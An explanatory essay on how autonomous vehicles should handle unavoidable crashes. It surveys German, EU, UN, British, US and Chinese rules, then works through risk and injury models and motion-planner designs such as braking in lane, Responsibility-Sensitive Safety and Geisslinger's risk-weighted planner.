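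1. The software may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.
2. Nobody may "offset victims against one another".
3. "General programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable."
4. Those who help to create the risks of mobility "must not sacrifice non-involved parties".

The ban on ranking people has no exceptions. The law firm Bird & Bird writes in *Guidance notes on automated driving published* that the system may "in no circumstances" prioritise people in this way. The second and third parts are harder to reconcile, because a program that reduces the number of injuries seems to offset victims against one another.

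The Commission's answer depends on when the choice is made. When programmers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. A general program that minimises injuries can then be in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms, provided it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects people overall although a few will suffer side effects.

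This is the argument from advance agreement again, with a condition that Gogoll and Müller left out. The policy of swerving in the imaginary town fails this condition because it makes the walkers less safe. Part 4 leads to the same result more directly. Suppose instead that a car has lost its brakes at a junction and must hit either a vehicle with four people in it or a vehicle with one. Car users can't predict which of the two they will be in, so the argument for minimising injuries is much stronger in this case.

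The members refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to rescue several, and they held that nobody has a duty of solidarity to give up their life for others. But they thought it might be reasonable to choose the course that kills the fewest people when several are already in immediate danger. They had not finished debating this and recommended further study.

Rule 8 explains why designers can't just copy what courts excuse in human drivers. A driver who kills one person to save others in an emergency acts unlawfully in Germany, but a court may find that he was not to blame. The court makes that judgment afterwards, about one person in one situation. A programmer who has had months to think has a much weaker claim to the same leniency.

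### Section 1e, and whether Germany forbids counting lives

The Commission's rules are only advice, but section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which parliament added in 2021, is binding. To get an operating permit, a car with an autonomous driving function needs an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If every option would harm some legally protected interest, it must take account of the importance of those interests and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, it must apply "no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

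Parliament adopted the Commission's ban on ranking people, but not its ban on offsetting victims or its protection for uninvolved people. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic of its members, so a planner that counts each person as one and steers towards the smaller group does not break the third condition. It also fits the first condition, since fewer deaths means less harm.

The German texts therefore forbid ranking people by age, sex and the like, but they don't forbid counting lives as such. Counting is easiest to defend among people who are already in danger, and hardest to defend as a reason to endanger someone who was safe, because the Commission rejected this outright and the Constitutional Court would probably be hostile to it. A manufacturer's lawyer could reply that parliament knew of the Commission's rule and chose not to enact it. That is a fair point about the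 statute, but parliament can't override Article 1, so a manufacturer would take a large legal risk by programming a car to swerve onto an occupied pavement.

The passenger's position in the wall case is less clear. He counts as involved, but the Commission's remark about solidarity suggests that the software should not simply sacrifice him either.

### The EU regulation

A year later, the European Commission adopted a similar rule, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets conditions for approving the automated driving system (ADS) of a fully automated vehicle. It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and automated valet parking.

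In critical situations, the automated driving system must detect the risk of a collision and brake or steer evasively to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions and minimise the risks to occupants and other road users. If some risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not use "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside it. The strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash should also consider the vulnerability of the road users involved.

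The EU rule on occupants forbids a car that puts its passenger's life ahead of a pedestrian's, but it does not forbid the reverse, which Kauppinen favours. A car designed that way would still have to meet the general duty to minimise risks to occupants. Germany's Section 1e has no equivalent rule, so the EU text is stricter on this point.

Accounting for vulnerability is hard to reconcile with the ban on using personal characteristics. Giving a cyclist more room than a lorry is easy to defend, because cycling is a way of travelling rather than a personal characteristic. But suppose a planner predicts that an 80-year-old will suffer worse injuries than a 30-year-old from the same impact, and steers towards the 30-year-old. It is designed only to reduce harm, yet it has weighted the two people by age. On a cautious reading of the ban, a planner may consider what kind of road user someone is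 but nothing else about them. Even then, it is unclear whether a planner may consider a motorcyclist's helmet, since a helmet is equipment that affects vulnerability.

The regulation contains no rule about the number of casualties or about uninvolved people. It leaves much to the manufacturer, who defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers. The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall level of risk to occupants and other road users than with a comparable manually driven vehicle. Because overall risk can fall while one group's risk rises, the swerving policy could pass this test even though it leaves every pedestrian worse off.

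In March 2026 the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for valet parking and left those on unavoidable harm unchanged. Until then, every driverless type was limited to 1,500 registrations a year in the EU, and the new rules prepare for lifting that limit for valet parking. A parking system may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with anything in, entering or crossing its path ahead. Because it can nearly always stop at that speed, the regulator can require it to avoid hitting anyone and has little need for a rule about choosing between victims.

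### UN Regulation No. 185

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for the parties to a separate treaty, which include the United States.

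Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July 2026, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It could take effect at the end of January 2027.

These rules mostly govern how a manufacturer proves that its system is safe. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case, and monitoring of vehicles in service. A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is safe enough. The evidence must come from virtual, track and road testing, according to the summary of the companion text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

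The most important provision for emergencies is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause collisions", as worded in an early-2026 draft of the global technical regulation (quoted in Alliance for Automotive Innovation, 2026). The Alliance, which represents the US car industry, supported the regulation as a whole but called this requirement unachievable, because sensors get obscured, other people behave unpredictably and cars need distance to stop. It wanted a ban on unreasonable risk instead.

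An older UN rule for lane-keeping systems is more modest. In the text published by Lexploria, a legal research service, the system must not cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one". The system must therefore swerve when the escape path is clear, but the rule doesn't specify what it should do when somebody is standing in that path.

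A rule against causing collisions seems to favour staying in lane. If five people run into the road and the car brakes but still hits them, the manufacturer can argue that the pedestrians caused the crash. If the car swerves and hits a man on the pavement, it has clearly caused that collision. The rule restates the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a question about causation, which doesn't make the distinction easier to apply. In the original pavement case, for example, the car's brakes have failed, so the car could be the cause of the crash whether or not it swerves.

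Regulators and engineers are still arguing about how crashes should count when judging whether an automated vehicle meets the rules. The standards body SAE proposed that manufacturers find the root cause of every crash in their road tests of automated vehicles and, if the system contributed, show what they have fixed before approval (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the proposal). Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, would stop treating every collision as a failure to meet the rules, since a car can't avoid someone who suddenly appears in front of it.

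None of these provisions sets a rule for ranking people or counting them. A planner that meets the requirement not to cause collisions could still need a rule for crashes that other people cause, and the manufacturer would have to justify that rule in its safety case.

A safety case is also harder to write for end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to the driving decision. In October 2026 Japan asked the UN working group to look at these systems. As GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports, Japan was worried that nobody can see clearly how such a model decides. A manufacturer can show an inspector that a cost function has no term for age, but it is much harder to show that a trained model has not learned to treat children and adults differently. At the same meeting, Britain pointed out that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements.

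### Great Britain's draft principles

Britain has taken a looser approach. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must take into account when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The Department for Transport published a draft in *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June and consulted on it until 9 September.

The act sets the minimum at the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. The government decided against a higher standard on the grounds that nobody had defined a measurable one, that the UN rules use the same benchmark, and that extra demands would delay cars it expects to save lives. The department also argues that this standard is already higher than the average driver's, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought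 the standard unambitious for machines that react faster than humans.

The standard is also a poor guide to what a programmer should choose for unavoidable crashes. A careful and competent driver with half a second to react will probably just brake, and nobody would call her careless for choosing the wrong side of the road. The programmer, unlike her, has time to deliberate.

Three of the ten principles concern harm. Under Principle 3, which covers hazards, a vehicle should take timely action "to avoid or minimise harm". Under Principle 7, it should interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision, including children, older adults and disabled people. Under Principle 6, it should minimise risk to occupants and other road users while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", and should minimise the potential for harm when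 a risk arises.

The draft's wording on groups is its most useful part, because it blocks a policy that lowers total casualties by moving risk onto pedestrians. The swerving policy would probably fail, although "disproportionate" is open to interpretation. Principle 1, on obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, also counts against driving onto a pavement.

The British draft does not ban weighting people by personal characteristics. Principle 7 mentions age and disability, but as reasons for consideration around vulnerable people, not for ranking them in a crash. A designer who gave children extra weight could claim some support from the draft, but the design would break the EU rule.

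The government left out several suggested principles. It thought the ability to drive without human monitoring was already implicit in the statement. It left cyber resilience, explainability, seat belts, software updates and cooperation with investigations to other parts of the regulatory system. It also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because for some years British fleets will be too small to give statistically meaningful results, and because collision figures arrive long after a vehicle has been authorised.

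The draft's most important omission here is explainability. Unless another part of the system requires manufacturers to explain how their software makes decisions, an inspector may be unable to find out whether a car would swerve onto a pavement. Some respondents to the department's earlier exercise had listed transparent, risk-based decisions among the behaviours they wanted from automated vehicles, and the draft has no principle for that either. The summary of that exercise, also called *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), records 80 responses, none from a disability group, so the people Principle 7 singles out had little organised say in it.

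### The United States and China

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which by law must be objective. The Alliance argues that neither "competent and careful" nor a duty to obey traffic rules meets that requirement, because states and cities write the traffic laws and often leave room for judgment. Adopting the global technical regulation does not by itself change American law. NHTSA, the federal regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country then begins its own process and may decide that it can't incorporate the rules.

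NHTSA's guidance is voluntary. In 2016 the agency asked manufacturers to describe how their vehicles resolve ethical conflicts, but it dropped this topic a year later. It is now rewriting the guidance and will take comments until July 2027. It has proposed fifteen possible chapters, including ones on safety cases, work zones and behaviour after a crash, but none is specifically about who should bear unavoidable harm.

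China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. It covers systems that can hand control back to a person and systems that don't need one within their operating limits. If the person fails to take over, the car must bring itself to a low-risk stop and be able to change lanes to do so, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Chinese officials told the UN that their national rules build on the global draft and are more detailed.

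### A checklist for designers

The table covers Germany, the EU and Great Britain, with the British entries based on the draft principles. American federal guidance does not rule out any of these designs. The UN and Chinese provisions described above cover causing crashes and stopping safely, but not how to choose between potential victims.

| Design | Germany | EU | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
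| Damage property to spare a person | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Weight people by age or sex | Forbids | Forbids | Leaves open |
| Put occupants' lives ahead of those outside | Leaves open | Forbids | Leaves open |
| Steer towards the smaller of two groups already in danger | Leaves open; the Commission leaned towards allowing it | Leaves open | Leaves open; Principle 6 favours it |
| Swerve onto an occupied pavement to reduce deaths | Statute leaves open; the Commission opposed it | Leaves open | Leaves open; Principles 1 and 6 count against it |
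| Hit a wall and kill the passenger to save more people | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Only brake, even when a clear escape path exists | Leaves open, but hard to square with the duty to avoid harm | Leaves open, but hard to square with the duty to avoid foreseeable collisions | Leaves open; Principle 3 counts against it |

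## Estimating risk and deciding how much may be traded for speed

A legal duty to minimise harm, like the one in Germany's Section 1e, leaves open how a car should estimate who would get hurt on each path and how badly. Engineers usually calculate risk, or expected harm, by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) presents a planner that uses this measure, along with its code. At each time step, the planner generates many possible paths and calculates the risk to every nearby road user on each one. It then compares the paths with each other and with a limit on risk.

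### Predicting who will be where

A neural network predicts where each road user will be at a series of future moments. For each moment, it gives a most likely position and a bell curve around it that represents the uncertainty. The planner then calculates the probability of a collision by adding up the part of the curve where the car and the other road user would overlap.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is about to pass a cyclist, and the prediction of the cyclist's sideways position has a standard deviation of half a metre. If the car leaves a gap of one metre, they collide if the cyclist strays at least two standard deviations towards the car, which has a probability of about 2.3 per cent. With a gap of a metre and a half, the cyclist would have to stray at least three standard deviations, which has a probability of about 0.13 per cent, making a collision about seventeen times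 less likely.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a method that needs less computing time. The software first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if that road user moved exactly as predicted, and it calculates a collision probability only if they would. A cyclist whose predicted path runs ten centimetres clear of the car therefore counts as facing no risk, so the estimate gives the planner no reason to leave more room.

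Geisslinger and colleagues count only the uncertainty about other people's movements, and leave out the chance that the sensors miss someone or that the car fails to follow its planned path exactly. For each path, they use the highest risk to each road user at any moment. Adding up the risks from every moment would count the same collision several times, because a cyclist who is in the way now will probably still be in the way a tenth of a second later. The drawback of using the highest risk is that driving close beside a cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than doing so for an instant.

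### From a collision to an injury

A common measure of severity is Δv ("delta-v"), the change in a road user's speed during the collision. Researchers relate it to the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) explains that this scale runs from 1 for minor injuries to 5 for life-threatening ones.

The harm model of Geisslinger and colleagues has two steps. Mechanics gives the change in speed for road user A in a collision with B:

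Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which the two come together, and the fraction gives the lighter one the larger share of it. A logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, then turns the change in speed into harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv_A − c_area))

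H is the probability that A suffers an injury of grade 3 or worse. The constants c₀ and c₁ set where the curve rises and how steeply, and c_area adjusts for the part that takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted these constants to NHTSA's sample of US crash reports, with one curve for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists.

Take a car with a mass of 1,500 kg that crosses a junction at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and hits the side of a cyclist riding at 5 m/s (18 km/h). The cyclist and bicycle have a mass of 100 kg. They meet at a right angle, so cos α is zero and they come together at √(12² + 5²) = 13 m/s. The changes in speed are:

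- **Cyclist:** 1,500/1,600 × 13 ≈ 12.2 m/s
- **Car:** 100/1,600 × 13 ≈ 0.8 m/s

Li and Okhrin use the same formula with c₀ = 4.457, c₁ = 0.177 and c_area = 0.244 for an impact from the side. These values make sense if speeds are in metres per second. H is then about 0.11 for the cyclist and 0.013 for someone in the car, whose frontal impact needs no area adjustment. If the planner estimates a 10 per cent probability of this collision, the cyclist's risk is 0.011 and the occupant's is 0.0013.

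The cyclist's figure is probably too low, because Li and Okhrin's constants appear to describe people inside vehicles. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025) uses German crash data, and its injury curve for cyclists is higher throughout and rises more sharply than its curve for people in a car. The occupant's figure is probably too high, because the formula gives 0.011 even when the speed doesn't change, so nearly all of the 0.013 comes from the shape of the curve.

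A cyclist hit by a car takes almost all of the speed change, whatever the car's mass, so a simpler model can work for people outside vehicles. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) predicts injuries to cyclists and pedestrians from the car's collision speed alone. Mass matters much more when two cars collide. If a 2,000 kg car hits a 1,000 kg one, the people in the lighter car experience two thirds of the speed change.

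### What the harm model leaves out

Geisslinger and colleagues excluded some facts from their model on ethical grounds. They left out property damage because avoiding personal injury takes priority over it. They also left out age, sex and quality of life, which keeps the model within the German and EU bans on weighting people by personal characteristics. This makes the model somewhat less accurate, since a frail cyclist and a fit one get the same H.

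They also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disabling injury. Using the probability of a grade 3 injury or worse avoids that question, but it counts a serious injury that heals the same as a death. A planner that minimises this probability could accept an extra death to save two other people from broken legs.

The car also generally can't tell how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what airbags protect them. In the crash data, impacts on the driver's side looked worse than impacts on the other side only because the driver's seat is occupied more often. Geisslinger and colleagues corrected this by treating the two sides alike.

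The planner counts road users, not vehicle occupants, so each vehicle gets one harm value whether it carries one person or four. This matters a great deal for casualty minimisation. If a car with failed brakes must hit one of two similar vehicles at a junction, the model gives it no reason to spare the fuller one. Foot's tram driver, by contrast, could count the men on each track.

### Does uncertainty make the tram case irrelevant?

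Goodall complained that the familiar stories about self-driving cars assume that deaths are almost certain, and Nyholm and Smids listed certainty as one difference between the trolley problem and real crashes. Geisslinger made a similar point in a statement from his university, TUM (2023), saying that traffic doesn't divide into clear-cut cases and that his algorithm weighs risks across thousands of possible behaviours.

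Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, reply that thought experiments can include uncertainty. They suggest a switch that has an 80 per cent chance of diverting the trolley. With five people on the trolley's current track and one on the other, throwing the switch leads to an expected 1.8 deaths (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5), compared with five if nobody does. Throwing the switch reduces expected deaths as long as it has any chance of working.

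One can also reply that distributing risk is the same choice spread over many cases. Suppose a setting keeps cars slightly further from oncoming traffic and slightly closer to cyclists, and so moves a one-in-a-million chance of serious injury from the occupants to the cyclist each time a car overtakes. Nobody picks a victim in any single manoeuvre, but across a hundred million manoeuvres, about a hundred cyclists will be seriously injured instead of about a hundred car occupants. The person who chose the setting could have known this, though not which cyclists would be injured.

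That reply works well for casualty minimisation, but constraints are harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. A rule against killing an uninvolved person is clear when the death is certain. If the rule forbids any chance of killing one, no car may drive past an occupied pavement. If it allows small chances, someone has to set a threshold, and enough permitted risks will still add up to a death. A designer can partly avoid this problem by forbidding specific manoeuvres, such as driving onto an occupied pavement, instead of limiting probabilities.

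Basl and Behrends have a different objection to trolley cases, based on machine learning. They imagine two programmers arguing over how much of a car's training data should consist of unavoidable crashes. More crash data might improve the car's behaviour in those crashes but make it worse at ordinary driving, or even get it into crashes more often. Suppose that including unavoidable crashes would save four lives a year in such crashes but lead to ten more deaths in other situations. A programmer who wants to save as many lives as possible should then leave them out of the training data, even if the car will occasionally veer into five people to spare one.

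This is a good argument about systems that learn their whole behaviour from examples. It applies less to a planner like Geisslinger's, which uses a neural network to predict movements but scores the paths with a formula. Programmers can change how that formula treats unavoidable crashes without retraining the system for ordinary driving. A manufacturer who wants EU approval also can't ignore crashes altogether, because the regulation requires the car to minimise risks in critical situations.

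### Why a car has to accept some risk

Most choices about risk are made in ordinary driving. IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that funded Geisslinger's planner, points out that even deciding when to brake and how much distance to keep affects who bears more risk.

A vehicle that accepted no risk couldn't move, because the bell curve around a predicted position never quite reaches zero and every path therefore carries some probability of a collision. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. *L2B* (2020) describes how, in a dense enough crowd, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or takes an unnecessary detour. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes this partly to overcautious predictions, which together cover all the free space. Even perfect predictions of each person's path wouldn't solve the problem unless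 the software also accounted for people and robots making room for each other. Stopping on a road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not stop in time.

The designer has to decide how much risk to accept to save a given amount of time. Geisslinger and colleagues include mobility, safety and comfort as separate terms in their cost function, and note that mobility often conflicts with safety. They also observe that authorities already make this trade when they set speed limits and rules on following distance.

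In the junction example, slowing from 12 to 9 m/s lowers the cyclist's H from 0.11 to about 0.076. It also gives the car and the cyclist more time to avoid the collision. Driving the last hundred metres before the junction at the lower speed delays the car by less than three seconds.

Overtaking shows the trade more clearly. If a car follows a cyclist at 5 m/s for 500 metres instead of passing and driving at 12 m/s, its occupants lose about 58 seconds. Suppose that passing carries a one-in-ten-million chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. Planner weights that give waiting and passing the same score then equate one serious injury with about 18 years of saved travel time, even if the programmers never considered that figure.

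Overtaking a cyclist quickly may save a car's occupants a minute, but it puts much of the danger on the cyclist. Foot's argument about the tram driver doesn't help to justify this trade, because the tram driver will injure someone whatever he does, whereas the car can wait behind the cyclist. The best defence is that cyclists also benefit when traffic keeps moving, but they benefit less from fast overtaking than the car's occupants do.

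Some planners wait when overtaking would be risky. Li and Okhrin tested theirs behind a cyclist on a narrow two-way road with oncoming traffic. The version trained only for ordinary driving goals tried to overtake and left a small gap, while the version trained with a penalty for everyone's risk stayed behind. Across 75 test scenarios, this second version also had a lower risk for its own car than a version trained to protect only itself. Caution towards others may therefore delay the occupants without making them less safe.

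Speed also affects whether an emergency arises. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) simulates a pedestrian stepping out from between two parked cars. One planner tracks the areas it can't see. It detects the pedestrian at 6.5 metres, stops briefly and lets them cross. The other planner keeps its original speed, detects the pedestrian at 5 metres and swerves, missing them by 30 centimetres. This saves a few seconds, but the pedestrian could have closed that gap with a single step.

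### Whose risk should the planner reduce?

Two road users can face different risks from the same manoeuvre. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The automated car may estimate its own risk as low because it has an accurate plan of its own movement, but the other driver doesn't know it is about to cut in. The severity of a collision can also differ between road users, as it does for a car and a cyclist.

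Tolksdorf and colleagues built three planners. One minimises the risk to the automated vehicle, one the risk to other road users, and one the average of the two. All three are also designed to keep to a set path and speed, so each trades risk against progress. They ran the planners in 683 simulated scenarios, made up of 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenes from recorded traffic on a US motorway. They also set the other road users' uncertainty about what the automated vehicle will do to low, moderate and high levels.

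Compared with the planner that protected only its own vehicle, the planner that considered everyone raised its vehicle's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The combined risk was equal or lower at every setting, both on average and at its peak. This can't be inferred from the percentages alone because they have different baselines.

The extra protection reduced the distance the vehicle travelled only slightly. The table gives the average distance in metres for each type of scenario, with ranges across the three settings.

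| Scenarios | Minimises own risk | Minimises everyone's risk | Minimises others' risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 92.6 | 91.6–94.2 | 91.0–99.7 |
| T-junctions | 52.3 | 51.7–52.0 | 46.4–51.2 |
| Motorway | 109.0 | 108.2–109.5 | 101.4–110.0 |

Taking everyone into account changed the distance the vehicle travelled by less than 2 per cent in either direction. When merging, the vehicle even got further if the others could predict its movements well, because it could then drive more assertively. It held back when its movements would be hard for them to predict.

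The planner that considered only other people had the highest total risk. It put its own vehicle in much more danger, yet it didn't consistently make others safer than the planner that considered everyone did. At T-junctions, on the high setting, it covered 11 per cent less distance than the self-protecting planner and was still closer on average to the nearest vehicle.

The planner that considers only the risk to the other driver probably did poorly because it leaves out its own uncertainty about where that driver will go. Tolksdorf and colleagues calculate this risk from the driver's most likely path and add only the driver's uncertainty about the automated vehicle. The poor result is therefore weak evidence against Kauppinen's view that the passenger should bear more of the risk, since a planner could give the passenger less weight and still account for both kinds of uncertainty.

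The simulation has other limits. The other road users never react to the automated vehicle, for example by braking or making room for it. Tolksdorf and colleagues set these road users' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. They base severity on kinetic energy rather than injury data, and none of the three scenario types centres on pedestrians or cyclists. The percentages describe calculated risk in traffic between vehicles, and the number of injuries on real roads could change by quite different amounts.

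### When a wrong estimate reverses the choice

In one of the merging scenarios, the planner that considers everyone chooses a different manoeuvre depending on the uncertainty assumed in other drivers' expectations. With the low setting, it accelerates into a narrow gap between two vehicles. With the moderate or high setting, it slows down and merges behind both, even though the traffic and the weights are the same.

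Predictions of movement can also be wrong. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same prediction network as Geisslinger's planner and found that it often predicted physically impossible movements and was too confident about the first few moments. Whenever a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with a simpler one that assumes constant speed and turn rate. This check doesn't catch predictions that are physically possible but wrong.

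An error in the injury curve can even send a car towards the wrong person. Suppose the 1,500 kg car from the junction example is travelling at 12 m/s and can't brake. If it stays in lane, it will certainly hit the back of a stationary car of the same mass. If it swerves, it has a 30 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist and will otherwise miss everyone. With one person in each car and Li and Okhrin's constants, the total risk is:

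- **Stay in lane:** 0.032 + 0.021 ≈ 0.054
- **Swerve:** 0.3 × (0.11 + 0.013) ≈ 0.038

The planner swerves, but a modest error in either of two numbers is enough to reverse the choice. Staying in lane has the lower total if the cyclist's true H is above about 0.17, or if the chance of hitting the cyclist is above about 42 per cent instead of 30.

Constants that describe people inside vehicles will understate the harm to cyclists in every crash, so every car that uses them will steer towards cyclists too readily, and the errors won't average out over a fleet. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that any bias in the risk model automatically affects their planner's ethical decisions. A hard rule against swerving into a cyclist's path would not depend on the injury curve, although the car would still have to recognise the cyclist.

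## Combining harm and constraints in a road vehicle's planner

Hard rules alone don't determine which of the permitted paths a car should take, or what it should do when every path breaks a rule. Engineers have proposed several ways to combine rules with estimates of harm. The simplest is to have the car respond the same way in every emergency.

### Braking in lane

A car with this default brakes as hard as it can and stays in its lane, whoever is in front of it. The software needs no injury curve, and an inspector can easily test what it does. UN Regulation No. 157, the older rule for lane-keeping systems, comes close to requiring this. As Hölzer explains, the car may swerve only under three conditions:

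- Swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and for other road users.
- The car won't collide with anyone in its new path.
- No vehicle in the next lane has to brake unmanageably hard.

The regulation covers cars that can ask a person to take over, but Hölzer points out that a request made moments before a crash is useless, so the software has to decide in these cars too. The condition about the new path rules out swerving onto an occupied pavement, however many people are in the road.

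*Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* argues that the default, braking in a straight line, is always the least risky choice in an emergency, given tyre grip and how little the car can know. Any grip a tyre uses for turning is unavailable for braking. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and its tyres can slow it or push it sideways at up to 8 m/s². If someone appears 10 metres ahead, full braking cuts the speed at impact to about 8 m/s. If the car instead uses all its grip to turn and still hits somebody, it hits them at nearly 15 m/s.

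"Always" is too strong. If the person appears 12 metres ahead, the same car can't stop in time, because it needs 14 metres. Moving two metres sideways takes only about 11 metres of road, ignoring the time needed to turn the wheel and straighten up. The car should swerve if it detects that the next lane is empty. Braking also doesn't help in the original pavement case, because the brakes have failed.

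### Never being at fault

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a more elaborate set of rules, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. It aims to ensure that an automated car is never to blame for a crash, although other people may still drive into it. One rule sets the minimum gap to the vehicle in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

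Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle in front. The formula assumes that the vehicle in front suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking anyone should expect. The car behind accelerates at a during its response time ρ, then brakes at b. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the car needs a gap of about 40 metres.

Rules like this mostly affect how a vehicle drives before an emergency starts, and they don't require anyone to put a number on an injury. But they depend on the assumed values. If the vehicle in front hits a stationary lorry, it stops faster than B allows for, and the car behind may run into it despite keeping the required gap.

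The model also requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. This rule does not cover cases where every path hits somebody. In those cases the model, like the UN rule against causing collisions, favours staying in lane, whether two people have run into the road or twenty. Geisslinger (2024) warns in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* that cars relying on responsibility alone could put avoiding blame ahead of preventing crashes.

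### When every path breaks a rule

Another design first excludes paths that break hard rules, then picks the least harmful of the remaining paths. Hübner and White's proposal to keep uninvolved people out of a crash works this way.

This design fails when the rules exclude every path. A car with failed brakes may have people ahead of it and on both pavements, and it will still follow one of the excluded paths. The designer therefore has to specify which rule to relax first, which turns the design into a priority ordering, where a lower-ranked aim counts only between options that tie on every higher-ranked aim.

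Li and Okhrin describe an earlier planner that ranks road users in this way and reduces their collision risks in order of rank. Estimated risks almost never tie exactly, so if pedestrians rank first, such a planner will cut a pedestrian's risk from 0.0100 to 0.0099 even if this raises an occupant's risk from 0.01 to 0.5.

An engineer can treat nearly equal risks as ties, but this has a strange side effect. Suppose that any path within 0.001 of the lowest pedestrian risk counts as tied, and the car has three paths:

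| Path | Pedestrian's risk | Occupant's risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.0108 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.0116 | 0.01 |

Paths 1 and 2 tie, so the planner takes path 2, which is better for the occupant. If a parked van blocks path 1, path 2 then has the lowest pedestrian risk, path 3 ties with it, and the planner switches to path 3, even though it would not have taken path 1 anyway.

### How Geisslinger's planner sorts paths

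The planner that Geisslinger and colleagues designed uses a priority ordering to sort paths and a weighted sum to choose among them. Ten times a second, it generates paths for the next two seconds by combining different sideways positions with different speeds. It then assigns each path to one of four validity levels, from best to worst:

1. **Valid:** the car can follow the path, expects no collision and stays within the limit on risk.
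2. **Too risky:** the path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
3. **Collision:** the planned path runs into something.
4. **Physically invalid:** the car can't follow the path, for example because the turn is too sharp.

The planner considers only paths from the best level that contains any. It scores each valid path by adding up penalties for risk, lost time and discomfort. If no path is valid, it considers risk alone. The maximum acceptable risk is therefore weaker than a hard rule, because the car may exceed it when it has no alternative, though never just to save time.

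Geisslinger's thesis shows the effect of a risk limit on a rural road, where a car comes up behind a slow scooter while oncoming traffic is heavy. Without a limit, the penalty for lost time grows until the car overtakes. With a limit of one in ten million, every overtaking path is too risky, so the car stays behind the scooter without needing a specific rule about scooters or passing distances. This result depends on planning far enough ahead, because a planner that looks only one second ahead can begin to overtake before it can assess the danger.

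### How the planner scores risk

For the paths that remain, the risk part of the score is:

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

The w's are weights and n is the number of road users. (The preprint misprints the last term as a second total-risk term, but its text makes clear that responsibility belongs there.) The four terms are:

- **Total risk, J_B:** the average of everyone's risk.
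- **Equality, J_E:** the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over all pairs.
- **Worst-off, J_M:** the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is. The planner raises this figure to a power of at least one, which shrinks it, because it would otherwise dwarf the others.
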